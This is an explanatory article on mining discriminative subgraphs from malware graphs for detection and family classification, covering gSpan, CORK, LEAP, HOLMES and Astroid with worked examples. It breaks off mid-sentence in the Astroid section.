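# Discriminative subgraphs in malware graphs: how they are found, what they explain and how they can be misused

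## What is a malware graph, and how does a classifier use it?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or taking over a machine. A malware graph represents such a program as a network. Its points, or nodes, stand for pieces of the program, and its arrows, or edges, for relations between them, such as one piece of code passing control to another. Security researchers train classifiers on these graphs to separate malicious programs from harmless ones, or to name the group of related malware a program belongs to. A discriminative subgraph is a small part of such a graph that helps to tell one class of programs from the others.

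The older way to recognise malware is to compare a file with a list of known byte patterns, called signatures. Small edits to the source code can change the compiled bytes greatly, because the compiler may reorder instructions or flip branches. Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Call Graphs* that such edits barely change how control moves through the program, and this relative stability is the main argument for using graphs. But malware authors also restructure code on purpose to evade graph-based detectors, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes.

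### From code to graph

The control flow graph comes from compiler design. Allen (1970), in *Control Flow Analysis*, defined a basic block as a sequence of instructions that can be entered only at the first instruction and left only at the last. A control flow graph has basic blocks as its nodes and the possible jumps between them as edges.

Take a harmless program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and prints the total. A new block has to start wherever a jump can land, and a block has to end wherever the program can branch. That gives four blocks:

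- A: set the total to 0; set the counter to 1
- B: test whether the counter is at most 5
- C: add the counter to the total; raise the counter by 1
- D: print the total

Control passes from A to B. B leads to C if the test succeeds and to D if it fails, and C leads back to B. So the graph has four nodes and four edges: A→B, B→C, B→D and C→B. The program executes B six times and C five times, but the graph shows each block once.

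The graph records the loop and the branch but not the numbers. A program that adds the numbers up to 5,000 has the same graph, and so does one that multiplies where this one adds, unless the nodes carry a description of their instructions. One piece of source code can also produce quite different graphs, because a good compiler may work out the answer in advance and leave a single block that prints 15.

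A control flow graph usually covers one function, while a function call graph covers the whole program, with functions as nodes and calls from one function to another as edges. In a call graph, the loop above would shrink to one node with an edge to the printing function. The average call graph in the 10,057 Android apps that Hossain and colleagues collected has about 27,000 nodes and 58,000 edges. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) describes some systems that combine the two views by storing a numerical summary of each function's control flow graph in the matching node of the call graph.

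Analysts mostly get both graphs by static analysis, reading the code without running it. This covers every branch, including those that rarely execute. It works badly on packed malware, whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until the program starts, because the tool finds little more than the unpacking routine.

Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. The record can be used to build a system call dependency graph. A system call is a request to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data over the network, and an edge joins two calls when one uses the other's result. For example, a program that copies a file opens it, reads it using the handle returned by the first call, and writes out the data returned by the second, so the three calls form a short chain. Packing hides little of this, because a packed program still has to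 make its system calls. But the graph leaves out the computation between calls and anything the program didn't do during that run. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far et al., 2025) describes hybrid analysis as a way around both problems. Hybrid analysis first runs the packed program to expose its hidden code, then analyses that code statically.

### Families, and who names them

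*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines a malware family as a set of malicious files that come from the same source code. Malware authors keep revising their code to add features and avoid detection, so a family grows over time. A family is narrower than a type. For example, Emotet, known for email spam and stolen passwords, is one family of the type "trojan".

Detecting malware and naming its family are separate tasks. Detection has two possible answers, malicious or not, while family classification may have hundreds. A clue that helps with detection can be useless for naming the family. For example, packed code may be a good reason to suspect a file, but it does little to identify the family because many families pack their code.

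A classifier needs labelled examples to learn either task, and family labels take a long time to produce. An expert needs ten hours on average to analyse an unfamiliar sample fully, according to figures cited in *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021). Most researchers instead collect the verdicts of many antivirus scanners and treat them as votes, but scanners can use different names for the same family. The ClarAVy paper illustrates this with an invented report from nine scanners. Two report Andromeda, one Androm, two Gamarue and one Wauchos, which are all names for the same family. Another two give no family, and the last wrongly reports Zbot. If the aliases are counted separately, Andromeda and Gamarue tie with two votes each. If they are merged, Andromeda gets six votes and Zbot one.

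AVClass, a tool that *AndroTruth* (2025) describes as the de facto standard, automates this. It strips generic words out of the scanners' answers, merges aliases and picks the name with the most votes. Despite its popularity, it named the right family for only 46.78% of the samples in MOTIF, a collection of 3,095 Windows samples from 454 families with labels from published expert reports. A majority vote of scanners was right for 62.10%. In the 2025 tests, a later version of AVClass reached 51% to 54%, and ClarAVy, which learns how often each scanner confuses one family with another, reached 64%. For 18.64% of the MOTIF samples, no scanner gave the true name, so no way of counting votes could have found it.

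Some of these errors are mild. ClarAVy wrongly labelled 168 files in another collection as Zeus, but 133 of them belonged to offshoots built on Zeus's code. Even so, a subgraph that seems to mark the Zeus family in data labelled this way may instead mark a whole lineage, or a naming pattern that several scanners share.

### Two kinds of classifier

The simpler kind of classifier receives only a few summary statistics about the graph: the number of nodes and edges, the density (the share of all possible edges that exist) and measures of centrality, which describe how important a node's position in the graph is. The loop has 4 of the 12 edges that four nodes could have between them, so its density is one third. Its most central node is B, because every path from A has to pass through it. These statistics can be informative. For example, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Graph Mining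 for Cybersecurity* that the call graphs of malware tend to be dense. A standard method such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, can then learn which values go with which class. However, very different graphs can share the same statistics, and a classifier of this kind cannot point to a particular place in the program.

A graph neural network reads the nodes and edges directly. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as counts of its instructions. The network then goes through several rounds of message passing. In each round every node collects its neighbours' lists, averages them, combines the average with its own list and so obtains a new one. GraphSAGE, a common design, does this as follows, leaving aside a final rescaling:

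$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W\,[\,h_i,\ \operatorname{mean}_{j \in N(i)} h_j\,]\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list for node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the square brackets join the two lists end to end. $W$ is a table of weights that training adjusts. The simple function $\sigma$, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero, lets the network learn more than weighted sums.

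In the loop, each block starts with its number of steps, which is 2 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. A block's neighbours are the blocks with an arrow into it, and the weights are chosen so that each round adds the average of the neighbours' numbers to the block's own. A has no neighbours and stays at 2. B adds the average of A and C and becomes 3. C adds B's 1 and also becomes 3, while D adds B's 1 and becomes 2. A and C started with the same number but now differ, because each block's number now reflects its position in the graph. After a second round, D's number also depends on A and C, which are two arrows away.

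After the last round, the network pools the node lists into one list for the whole graph, often by averaging, and a final layer turns this list into a probability for each family. Pooling can give some nodes more weight than others. For example, *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) cuts each program into several graphs, one per behaviour, and weights every basic block by a maliciousness score before pooling.

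Graph neural networks do not always beat classifiers that use graph statistics. Hossain and colleagues compared both kinds on 126 family labels. A random forest on graph statistics reached 72.1% accuracy, and the best of three graph neural networks reached 71.7%. High accuracy is easier to reach here because harmless apps make up more than half of the collection. Macro-F1 is a stricter score that accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each class, then weights all classes equally. On that score, the forest got 14.9 out of 100 and the best network 3.5. The networks were at a disadvantage because their nodes carried only connection counts and no information about the code inside each function. On MalNet-Tiny, an older and easier collection with only five classes (four types of malware, plus harmless apps), the best network beat the forest by about nine percentage points of accuracy.

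The older collections were easy partly because they contain many near-identical apps. About 40% of the apps in MalNet-Tiny are repackaged copies of others, and when copies land in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by memorizing them. Average accuracy at naming the type also fell, from 74.9% to 56.4%, when the team trained its random forests on earlier apps and tested them on later ones, although the mix of harmless and malicious apps had also changed over those years.

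### Subgraphs, support and the cost of matching

A subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and some of the edges between them. In the example, B and C with the edges B→C and C→B form a subgraph, which is the loop. The support of a subgraph is the number or share of graphs in a collection that contain it. High support alone does not distinguish a malware family, because nearly every program has a loop somewhere, and this subgraph would be as common among harmless programs as in any family. Pattern-mining algorithms therefore look for subgraphs whose support differs between a family and other programs.

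To compute support, a program must repeatedly check whether a small pattern occurs inside a large graph. This task, called subgraph matching, involves assigning each node of the pattern to a different node of the large graph so that every edge of the pattern corresponds to an edge there and any labels agree. Some versions also require that if the pattern has no edge from one node to another, the large graph has none between the corresponding nodes in that direction. This stricter rule can change the count. For example, it prevents a pattern of two blocks joined by a single one-way arrow from matching B and C, because an arrow also runs from C back to B.

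VF2 is a widely used exact algorithm for subgraph matching, so it finds a match whenever one exists. It matches one pair of nodes at a time, checks after each step whether the partial match can still be completed, and backs up when it cannot. These checks often rule out most of the search, but not always. There are about 2 × 10<sup>44</sup> ways to assign ten pattern nodes to the nodes of a 27,000-node call graph. Subgraph matching is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that stays fast on every input as both graphs grow. Labels help a lot, since a node that stands for "open a file" can only match another of its kind. Computing support means repeating the search for each candidate pattern in each graph.

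### Patterns in the data and patterns in the model

Researchers use "subgraph" for two results that are easy to confuse. A mined pattern comes from comparing labelled collections of graphs, with no classifier involved. An explanatory subgraph comes from an explainer, a method that scores the parts of one input graph by their influence on a trained classifier. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) defines an explanatory subgraph as a compact subgraph $G_e$ of the input $G$ for which the classifier $f$ gives the same answer as for the whole graph, $Y_f(G_e) = Y_f(G)$. This condition does not use the true label.

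Suppose every sample in a malware family contains an unusual routine for scrambling its messages and was built with the same compiler, which adds its own start-up code. Mining may find both pieces of code, since both are common in the family and rarer elsewhere, but a classifier may have learned only the start-up code. If so, a good explainer will mark the start-up code, which correctly explains the classifier's decision but reveals little about what the malware does.

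Work on explaining graph neural networks has a similar split. *GraphFramEx*, by Amara, Ying and colleagues, lets users choose whether to focus on the phenomenon or the model. *PowerGraph* (2024) describes the first option as trying to explain the true labels and the second as trying to explain the labels that the model predicts. The parallel with mining is not exact, because even phenomenon-focused work can rely on a neural network. For example, *RAW-Explainer* (2025) feeds a subgraph back to a trained network to test whether it holds enough information to predict the true answer.

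A practical way to tell mined patterns from explanations of a classifier is to see what changes them. Correcting the family labels in the collection may change the mined patterns, but it doesn't affect the explanations of a classifier that is already trained. Those explanations may change if the classifier is retrained from a different random start, which leaves the mined patterns the same.

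## How are patterns that mark a malware family mined from labelled graphs?

Mining a family's patterns means comparing its graphs with those of other programs, such as harmless ones, but there are too many possible subgraphs to test them all. Zaki and Meira, in *Data Mining and Machine Learning*, point out that $m$ nodes have $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and that each pair may or may not have an edge. Ten nodes have 45 pairs, which allows about 35 trillion graphs even without labels. Hardly any of these occur in real programs, so mining algorithms build patterns from the edges found in real programs.

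### Growing patterns edge by edge

Yan and Han's *gSpan* (2002) describes an algorithm that takes a collection of graphs with labelled nodes and edges and returns every connected subgraph that appears in at least a chosen number of them, called the minimum support. gSpan starts with single edges and adds one edge at a time, growing each pattern as far as it can before backing up to try another.

gSpan uses the minimum support to skip part of the search. Every graph that contains a pattern also contains all of the pattern's parts, so support cannot rise as a pattern grows. If a pattern with three edges occurs in 4 programs and the minimum is 5, no larger pattern that contains it can reach 5, so gSpan drops it and does not extend it.

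Growth also produces duplicates. The edges of a triangle whose three nodes have different labels can be added in six orders, all of which give the same triangle. An algorithm that didn't detect this would count the triangle six times and then grow six copies of it.

gSpan avoids this with a canonical code, a standard way of writing each pattern down. To write a code, start at any node and walk along the edges, always going on to a new node if there is one and backing up if there is none. Number the nodes in the order of the walk. Then list the edges, giving for each one the numbers and labels of its two ends, plus the edge's own label if it has one.

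One pattern can have several codes. For example, a chain of three nodes labelled a, a and b has the code (0, 1, a, a), (1, 2, a, b) if the walk starts from the a at the end, and (0, 1, a, a), (0, 2, a, b) if it starts from the middle a and visits the other a first. gSpan sorts codes by fixed rules, much as a dictionary sorts words, and takes the smallest as canonical. Here the first code is the smallest, because the rules put going deeper ahead of branching. Two patterns are the same graph exactly when their smallest codes are equal. When gSpan grows a pattern and finds that its code is not the smallest, it drops that copy, since the search reaches the same pattern by another route.

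A new edge must also start from a node on the path that leads from the first node of the walk to the last. This rule prevents many duplicates from arising, and the search still reaches every frequent pattern.

Zaki and Meira work through an example with two graphs and a minimum support of 2. The smaller graph has two nodes labelled a and two labelled b. Both a's and one b form a triangle, and the other b is joined only to one of the a's. The larger graph is the same except for an extra edge between the two b's. Of the three kinds of edge, a–a, a–b and b–b, gSpan drops b–b immediately because it occurs only in the larger graph. gSpan generates 25 codes. Six represent patterns that occur in only one graph, and nine repeat a pattern that already has a smaller code. The remaining ten represent the frequent patterns, the largest of which is the entire smaller graph.

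gSpan counts support while it grows the patterns. For each pattern it finds all the placements, meaning all the ways of laying the pattern over each graph, and looks at the edges next to them. The a–a–b chain has three placements in each of the two graphs. Around them gSpan finds four possible extensions, three of which occur in both graphs. A graph counts once towards support however many placements it holds. As a pattern grows, gSpan only has to look at the graphs that contained the previous version.

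Earlier algorithms such as FSG joined pairs of frequent patterns into larger candidates and then checked each candidate against the data, and both steps were slow. On 340 chemical compounds, gSpan was 15 to 100 times faster than FSG. At a minimum support of 6.5%, it took 10 seconds, compared with the 10 minutes FSG's developers had reported for the same job. But those compounds had 27 nodes on average, about a thousandth of the size of the Android call graphs in the collection by Hossain and colleagues. A miner for malware also has to record which way each edge points, because edges in a program graph have a direction, unlike chemical bonds.

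### Why a frequent pattern may not help

gSpan does not look at class labels, so for a malware family it also returns the loops and start-up code that nearly every program has. Raising the minimum support makes this worse, because the patterns with the highest support tend to be the ones that occur everywhere.

Lowering the minimum lets in very rare patterns, which cannot help much either because they cover too few graphs, as Thoma, Cheng and colleagues note in *Near-optimal supervised feature selection among frequent subgraphs* (2009). The useful patterns lie in between, so researchers usually set the minimum low, and the miner returns thousands or even millions of patterns, most of them slight variations on one another. If a family shares a distinctive piece of code whose graph has 12 edges, every connected part of that graph is also a frequent pattern.

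Scoring each pattern by how unevenly it occurs in the two classes and keeping the best few removes the patterns that occur everywhere, but not the near-copies. If one variant scores well, the others score about as well, so the list can fill up with versions of the same piece of code.

### CORK: counting the pairs that still look alike

CORK, the method of Thoma and colleagues, scores a set of patterns as a whole. It represents each graph as a row of ones and zeros that records which of the chosen patterns the graph contains, then pairs every graph in class A with every graph in class B. A pair with identical rows is called a "correspondence", and the chosen patterns do not distinguish its two graphs. The score $q$ of a set is minus the number of correspondences, so the best possible score is 0.

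For a single pattern, two graphs look alike if both lack the pattern or both contain it:

$$q = -(A_0 B_0 + A_1 B_1)$$

$A_1$ is the number of graphs in class A that contain the pattern and $A_0$ the number that don't, and $B_1$ and $B_0$ are the same for class B. For a larger set $U$, the graphs fall into groups with identical rows, and the score adds up the products over all the groups:

$$q(U) = -\sum_{c} A_c B_c$$

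Here $A_c$ and $B_c$ are the numbers of graphs from each class in group $c$.

Suppose there are 10 graphs from a malware family and 10 from benign programs. Pattern S occurs in 8 of the family graphs and in 1 benign graph. Pattern T occurs only in the 2 family graphs that lack S.

| Chosen patterns | Pairs that look alike | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 10 | −100 |
| S | 2 × 9 + 8 × 1 | −26 |
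| T | 8 × 10 + 2 × 0 | −80 |
| S and T | 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 9 | −8 |

With no patterns selected, none of the 100 pairs of one family graph and one benign graph can be told apart. Selecting S leaves 26 pairs that can't be told apart. The 2 family graphs without S match the 9 benign graphs without it, which gives 18 pairs, and the 8 family graphs with S match the 1 benign graph that has it, which gives 8 more. T does poorly on its own because most family graphs don't contain it. S and T together leave only 8 pairs, all involving the benign graph that contains S.

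If a third pattern is S with one more edge and occurs in exactly the same 9 graphs, any method that scores patterns individually ranks it level with S and well above T. Choosing the two highest-ranked patterns, S and its near-copy, leaves 26 pairs, the same as S alone. CORK instead picks S and then T.

The gains shrink as the set grows. T on its own separates 20 pairs, since it distinguishes 2 family graphs from all 10 benign ones. After S it separates only 18 more, because S has already told those 2 family graphs apart from the one benign graph that contains S. This property of diminishing gains is called submodularity. If $U$ is part of a larger set $V$, and $X$ is any other pattern, then

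$$q(U \cup \{X\}) - q(U) \;\ge\; q(V \cup \{X\}) - q(V)$$

This holds because any pair that looks alike under the larger set $V$ also looks alike under $U$, which distinguishes fewer pairs. So if adding $X$ to $V$ separates a pair, adding $X$ to $U$ separates that pair too, and possibly others.

Submodularity matters because finding the best set of, say, 20 patterns would mean trying every combination. The cheap alternative is greedy selection, which takes the pattern with the best score, then the pattern that improves the score most in combination with it, and so on. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection comes within a fixed distance of the best answer for any score that has diminishing gains, never falls when the set grows, and starts at zero. CORK's $q$ starts at −100 in the example, so Thoma and colleagues add the total number of pairs:

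$$f(U) = |A|\cdot|B| + q(U)$$

This is the number of pairs that the set separates, which is 74 for S alone and 92 for S and T together. The theorem then implies that the greedy set separates at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) times as many pairs as the best set of the same size.

The greedy set can fall short of the best one. Suppose the same collection also has a pattern P, which occurs only in family graphs 1 to 5, and a pattern Q, which occurs only in family graphs 6 to 10. Each scores −50 alone. If S occurs in family graphs 1 to 8, greedy selection starts with S, because its score of −26 is the highest, and then adds Q. S and Q together separate 95 of the 100 pairs, well above the 63% bound, but P and Q together separate all 100.

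The theorem allows the greedy set to leave as many as 36 of 100 pairs unresolved, even when the best set separates them all. The guarantee also covers only the graphs in the collection, so patterns that separate those perfectly may still do badly on later variants of the family.

### Pruning with the score itself

CORK can run after gSpan, choosing from the finished list of frequent patterns, or inside it. The version inside gSpan uses the score to cut the search. Suppose the search has reached S and may go on to larger patterns that contain it. A larger pattern can only lose occurrences. Its best case is to lose all of them in one class and keep all of them in the other, which leads to this limit for any pattern $L$ that contains S:

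$$q(L) \le q(S) + \max\{A_1(B_1 - B_0),\; (A_1 - A_0)B_1,\; 0\}$$

For S the three terms are 8 × (1 − 9) = −64, (8 − 2) × 1 = 6, and 0, so no extension of S can score better than −26 + 6 = −20. An extension would reach −20 if it still occurred in all 8 family graphs but not in the benign one. If the search has already found a pattern that scores −15, it can skip all extensions of S. For a second pattern that occurs in 3 family graphs and 3 benign ones, all three terms are zero or below, so no extension can beat the pattern's own score of −58. Once gSpan has found S, which scores −26, it can skip the second pattern's extensions.

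Thoma and colleagues found these limits strong enough on most of their datasets to do without a minimum support. A minimum of 15% would exclude patterns like T, which occurs in only 2 of 20 graphs.

They tested CORK on eight anti-cancer screens, in which the graphs are chemical compounds, and on a set of 1,178 proteins. It chose between 15 and 66 patterns for each dataset, each with 2 to 12 nodes. They then trained the same type of classifier on the patterns chosen by CORK and by four other selection methods, and compared the results by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). CORK had the highest AUC on all eight screens. On one of them it reached 0.769, and the runner-up reached 0.724. On the proteins it reached 0.778, below the 0.800 of a method that ranks patterns by the difference in their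 support between the classes. Tsuda's method, which chooses patterns while training a classifier, was more accurate than CORK overall, but its choices depend on that classifier, whereas CORK's depend only on the data.

Selecting patterns during mining also saved time. On the proteins it took just under 11 minutes, while mining first and selecting afterwards took 20 minutes for each step. But the search can waste a lot of effort on the last few pairs. On one cancer screen, CORK had chosen 55 patterns and 11 pairs still looked alike. gSpan may have to go through the entire search tree to find out that no pattern would separate them. Stopping early does little harm to the results. On the proteins, the run that stopped once fewer than 1,000 pairs remained took 6 minutes, and its 8 patterns had an AUC of 0.765.

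CORK compares two classes, so a collection with 100 families has to be split into two-class problems, for example one family against everything else. What a pattern can mean depends on the class used for comparison. A subgraph that separates Mirai, a family that infects routers and cameras, from harmless programs may be common to many kinds of malware for such devices. Finding a subgraph specific to Mirai requires a comparison that includes related families with correct labels.

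### LEAP: skipping branches that resemble each other

Greedy selection still has to find the best next pattern among a huge number. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2008), in *Mining Significant Graph Patterns by Leap Search*, concentrated on that step. Their method, LEAP, looks for the single pattern with the highest score, where the score can be any of a wide range of measures. One of the two they tested is the G-test, a statistical test of whether a pattern's frequency in one class fits its frequency in the other:

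$$G = 2m\left(p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of family graphs, $p$ the share of them that contain the pattern, and $r$ the share of other graphs that contain it. S, with $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.1$, scores about 27. For a pattern like T, which never occurs in the other graphs, $r$ is zero and the score is infinite, so Yan and colleagues replace the zero with a small frequency. With $r = 0.01$, T scores about 9.

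Unlike support, this score can go up or down as a pattern grows, so the usual search method is branch and bound. Before following a branch, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the scores within it, and skips the branch if it has already found a pattern that scores higher. But this limit is loose. The best case for S is an extension that keeps all 8 family graphs and loses the benign one, which would score about 64, more than twice the score of S. A search that has found nothing better than S therefore has to follow the branch to the end. There are enormous numbers of rare, low-scoring patterns, and the search can spend most of its time on them.

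LEAP uses the fact that many patterns are near-copies of each other. In a collection of 10 family and 10 benign graphs, a pattern's support in the two groups can take only 121 combinations, from 0 in both to 10 in both. If the collection contains a million patterns, thousands of them on average must share each combination, and therefore the same score. Yan and colleagues observed that neighbouring branches of the search tree tend to have similar patterns, similar support and similar scores.

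Suppose the search has already explored every pattern that contains a subgraph $g$ plus a certain extra edge $e$. It now comes to the patterns that contain $g$ without $e$. If $e$ nearly always goes with $g$ in the data, then almost any pattern in the new branch has a twin in the old one, the same pattern plus $e$, which occurs in nearly the same graphs. LEAP skips the new branch if the following holds in both classes:

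$$\frac{2\,\Delta}{p(g+e) + p(g)} \le \sigma$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of graphs in the class that contain $g$, and $p(g+e)$ is the share that contain $g$ plus $e$. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in frequency between a pattern and its twin. The user sets the leap length, $\sigma$.

For example, take 50 family graphs and 50 benign ones, with $\sigma$ at 0.05. The subgraph $g$ occurs in 40 of the family graphs, and in 39 of these every occurrence of $g$ has the extra edge. So $\Delta$ is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, and the left-hand side is 0.04 / 1.58, or about 0.025, which is below $\sigma$. Suppose $g$ also occurs in 10 benign graphs. If all 10 always have the extra edge, LEAP skips the branch. If one of them lacks it, the left-hand side for the benign class is 0.04 / 0.38, or about 0.105, and LEAP searches the branch. The same single exception gives a larger value here because $g$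 is rarer in the benign class.

LEAP also changes the order of the search. It starts with a minimum support of 100%, finds the best pattern at that level, then repeatedly halves the minimum until the best score stops improving. The early rounds are quick because few patterns are so frequent, and in the datasets that Yan and colleagues examined, the best patterns were usually among the more frequent ones. A final round searches without any minimum support, but LEAP can discard most branches immediately because it already has a high score to compare them against.

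LEAP can miss the best pattern, because that pattern may be in a branch it skips. No theorem limits how much better the missed pattern might be than the one LEAP finds. In tests on 11 sets of chemical compounds, with $\sigma$ at 0.05, LEAP was up to 20 times faster than branch and bound. Its best patterns scored 3.5% lower on average on the G-test and 2% lower on information gain, which measures how much a pattern reduces uncertainty about the class. Setting $\sigma$ to 0 in the last round guarantees that LEAP finds the best pattern, because it then skips a branch only when the twins occur in exactly the same graphs. On a leukaemia dataset, this version was still much faster than branch and bound.

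A single best pattern will not cover a varied family. To build a classifier, Yan and colleagues ran LEAP repeatedly until every training graph contained at least one of the patterns it had found. The resulting classifiers had an average AUC of 0.72 on small samples, against 0.70 for a leading method that compares whole graphs.

CORK finds the best pattern at each step if its search runs to the end, and can go wrong only in how it combines those patterns, whereas LEAP can miss the best pattern itself. A score 3.5% below the best is unlikely to matter much in a classifier. An analyst who wants to read the pattern as a description of the family has more reason to be careful, because many other subgraphs may score nearly as well, and small changes in the collection can change which one scores highest.

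### Why mining is slow

The minimum support has the most visible effect on running time. *Grasping frequent subgraph mining for bioinformatics applications* compares six miners at different minimums. gSpan took 38 times as long at a minimum of 10% as at 50%. Three others took between 31 and 54 times as long, and the remaining two ran out of time at 10%. Malware mining often needs low minimums, because a family can consist of several variants that share little code. A pattern found in one variant may be the only thing that identifies that variant, as T was in the example.

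A high minimum support does not always help when the graphs are large. For example, a bot, a program that takes orders from a remote server, may have one central function that calls 30 different routines, one for each command. If every member of the family has this structure, any selection of those 30 calls is a connected pattern with 100% support. The miner would return all of the roughly one billion selections even at the strictest setting, although they all describe the same piece of code. Methods that prune by score can get through these patterns much faster than a plain frequent-pattern miner, because the selections have similar scores.

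Node labels reduce the work of matching. In the same example, if the 30 routines have different labels, each selection has only one placement in each graph, so checking it is trivial. If every function has the same label, there are just 30 different patterns, but a pattern with 10 calls has about 10<sup>14</sup> placements, since each call can match any of the 30 routines. gSpan goes through the placements to find extensions, so it would not finish in practice. Matching is easier in chemistry, where the compounds in the gSpan tests had 66 types of atom and the proteins in the CORK tests had 82 node labels. The blocks of a control flow graph have no natural labels of this kind. Without labels, the miner has to grow large patterns before it finds anything distinctive.

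Researchers can derive a block's label, for example from the kinds of instructions it contains, but labels can be too specific. If the label is the exact list of instructions, changing one instruction gives the block a new label, and a pattern that ten variants share may appear to occur in only one. Its support then falls below the minimum and the miner misses it. Coarse labels keep the variants together but make matching hard again.

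Matching is also needed after mining, because the system classifies a new program by checking which of the chosen patterns it contains. *A Deep Learning-based Fine-grained Hierarchical Learning Approach for Robust Malware Classification* (2020) describes a system that checks each program's control flow graph for 30,000 patterns. CORK never selected more than 66 patterns on chemical data, so careful selection can also save a lot of time at this stage.

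## How well have mined patterns identified malware?

The most direct way to use a mined pattern is as a signature that classifies any program containing it as malware, or as a member of the family. Analysts can read such a signature, unlike the weights of a trained classifier, because it consists of named system calls or parts of an app. The studies below differ in how much they rely on the pattern alone and in what evidence they use to show that it works.

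### Subtracting benign behaviour from one worm

Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel (2007), in *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior*, started from a single malware sample. They ran it for a few minutes on a Windows 2000 machine connected to a simulated internet, recorded its system calls and built a dependency graph of them. They did the same with six benign programs: the Firefox browser, two email programs and three installers. They chose programs that, like worms, send email, use the network or write to system folders.

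Their algorithm looks for minimal contrast subgraphs. A contrast subgraph occurs in the malware's graph but not in the benign program's, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a contrast. Suppose a browser reads and writes many entries in the registry, the Windows database of settings, but never adds to the list of programs that start with the computer. If a worm does, the minimal contrast is the short chain of calls that adds the entry. The algorithm keeps only connected patterns. Without this restriction, if a worm read ten files and a browser read five, six separate reads would count as a contrast, although the number of files read is weak evidence of intent.

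The team mined 16 email worms: ten versions of Netsky, three of Bagle and three of MyDoom. From Netsky.A, the algorithm recovered five of the seven behaviours that analysts at the antivirus company Symantec had listed. One was a chain of three system calls that makes a file in the system folder run every time the computer starts. The algorithm missed the worm copying itself as a ZIP file, because compression changed the data so much that no edge joined the calls that read it to the calls that wrote it. It also missed the worm's spread to network drives, which didn't happen during the recorded run.

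Across all 16 worms, the algorithm matched 97 of the 128 behaviours on Symantec's lists, or 76%. But it returned 1,417 patterns, so only about one in 15 matched a listed behaviour. Most of the others were queries about the system, or ordinary operations that the worm repeated more often than the benign programs did. Christodorescu and colleagues judged these safe to discard, although someone would first have to identify them.

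The team tested detection only briefly. Four later versions of Netsky matched the self-installation pattern from Netsky.A. The prototype detector could not process every version, and the team reported no false-alarm rate.

### Combining behaviours to cover many families

A pattern from one worm may not help much in identifying other malware. *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors* (Fredrikson, Jha and colleagues, 2010) describes HOLMES, a system that mines whole malware families and then searches for combinations of patterns that work across them. HOLMES uses the same type of graph, with extra node labels for sensitive targets such as the firewall settings.

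For each of six malware families, HOLMES ran a version of LEAP modified to return several high-scoring patterns that differ in structure. It mined 287 patterns from 72 samples. Different chains of system calls can have the same effect, so the patterns represented 109 distinct behaviours, and the team judged 77 of them likely to be malicious. One of the other 32 was changing the seed of the system's random number generator. Many malware samples did this and none of the benign programs did, so it separated the two groups well without being harmful.

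The patterns for Ldpinch, a family that steals passwords, read much like an analyst's report. In one, the malware sends the list of installed security fixes over the network. In another, it sets itself to start with the computer, and in a third, it adds itself to the programs that the firewall lets through. Symantec had described the first two, but the team knew of no earlier report of the third. HOLMES missed a behaviour that every database the team consulted listed for the virus Parite, which hides inside a running Windows process. The team suspected that a single two-minute run had not triggered the behaviour.

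A detector that requires all three Ldpinch behaviours would miss spyware that leaves the firewall alone. One that accepts any single behaviour would flag ordinary installers, which also set programs to start with the computer. HOLMES therefore builds a list of behaviour combinations and flags a program that has every behaviour in at least one of them.

Formal concept analysis supplies the candidates. It takes groups of malware samples and lists all the behaviours that each group shares. Here is an invented example with three samples and a benign installer:

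| Program | Starts with computer | Changes browser settings | Leaks list of fixes | Passes firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Malware 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Malware 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Installer | yes | yes | no | no |

All three samples and the installer start with the computer. Samples 1 and 2 and the installer also change the browser. Samples 1 and 3 both start with the computer and leak the list of fixes, while samples 2 and 3 both start with the computer and pass the firewall. Together, these last two combinations cover all three samples and exclude the installer.

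With many candidates, there are too many possible lists to try them all. HOLMES uses simulated annealing, a random search that adds or drops one combination at a time. It always accepts a change that reduces the number of benign programs flagged. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse to get out of dead ends, though less often as the search goes on. The user sets the minimum share of malware that the list must cover. With unlimited time, the search would reach the best list for the training data. In practice, it found its answers in about a minute. Mining took much longer, 12 to 48 hours for some network worms whose graphs had 10,000 to 20,000 nodes.

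The team built lists from 42 samples at a time and tested them on the rest of a set of 420, which came from twelve families not used in the mining. With the minimum coverage at 85%, HOLMES detected 86.56% of the test samples and flagged no benign programs. Two commercial detectors that also monitored behaviour detected 42.61% and 61.70%. Raising the minimum to 94% increased detection to 97.2%, but HOLMES then flagged 10.7% of the benign programs. At 100%, it detected 99.4% of the malware and flagged more than half of the benign programs.

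The malware in this test was "unknown" only in a limited sense. The behaviours came from other families, but the samples used to choose the combinations came from the same twelve families as the test samples.

### Signatures from two to five samples

HOLMES needs dozens of samples, but a new malware family may have only a few. *Automated Synthesis of Semantic Malware Signatures using Maximum Satisfiability* (Feng, Bastani and colleagues, 2017) presents Astroid, an Android tool that builds a signature from as few as two. Astroid uses static analysis to produce a graph of the app's components, such as screens, background services and receivers that react to system events. Edges show which component can start which. Other edges are labelled with suspicious properties, such as a service sending text messages or passing the phone's identity number to the internet.

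Astroid looks for the maximally suspicious common subgraph, which must occur in every given sample of the family and must carry as much suspicious information as possible. A property $y$ has the weight

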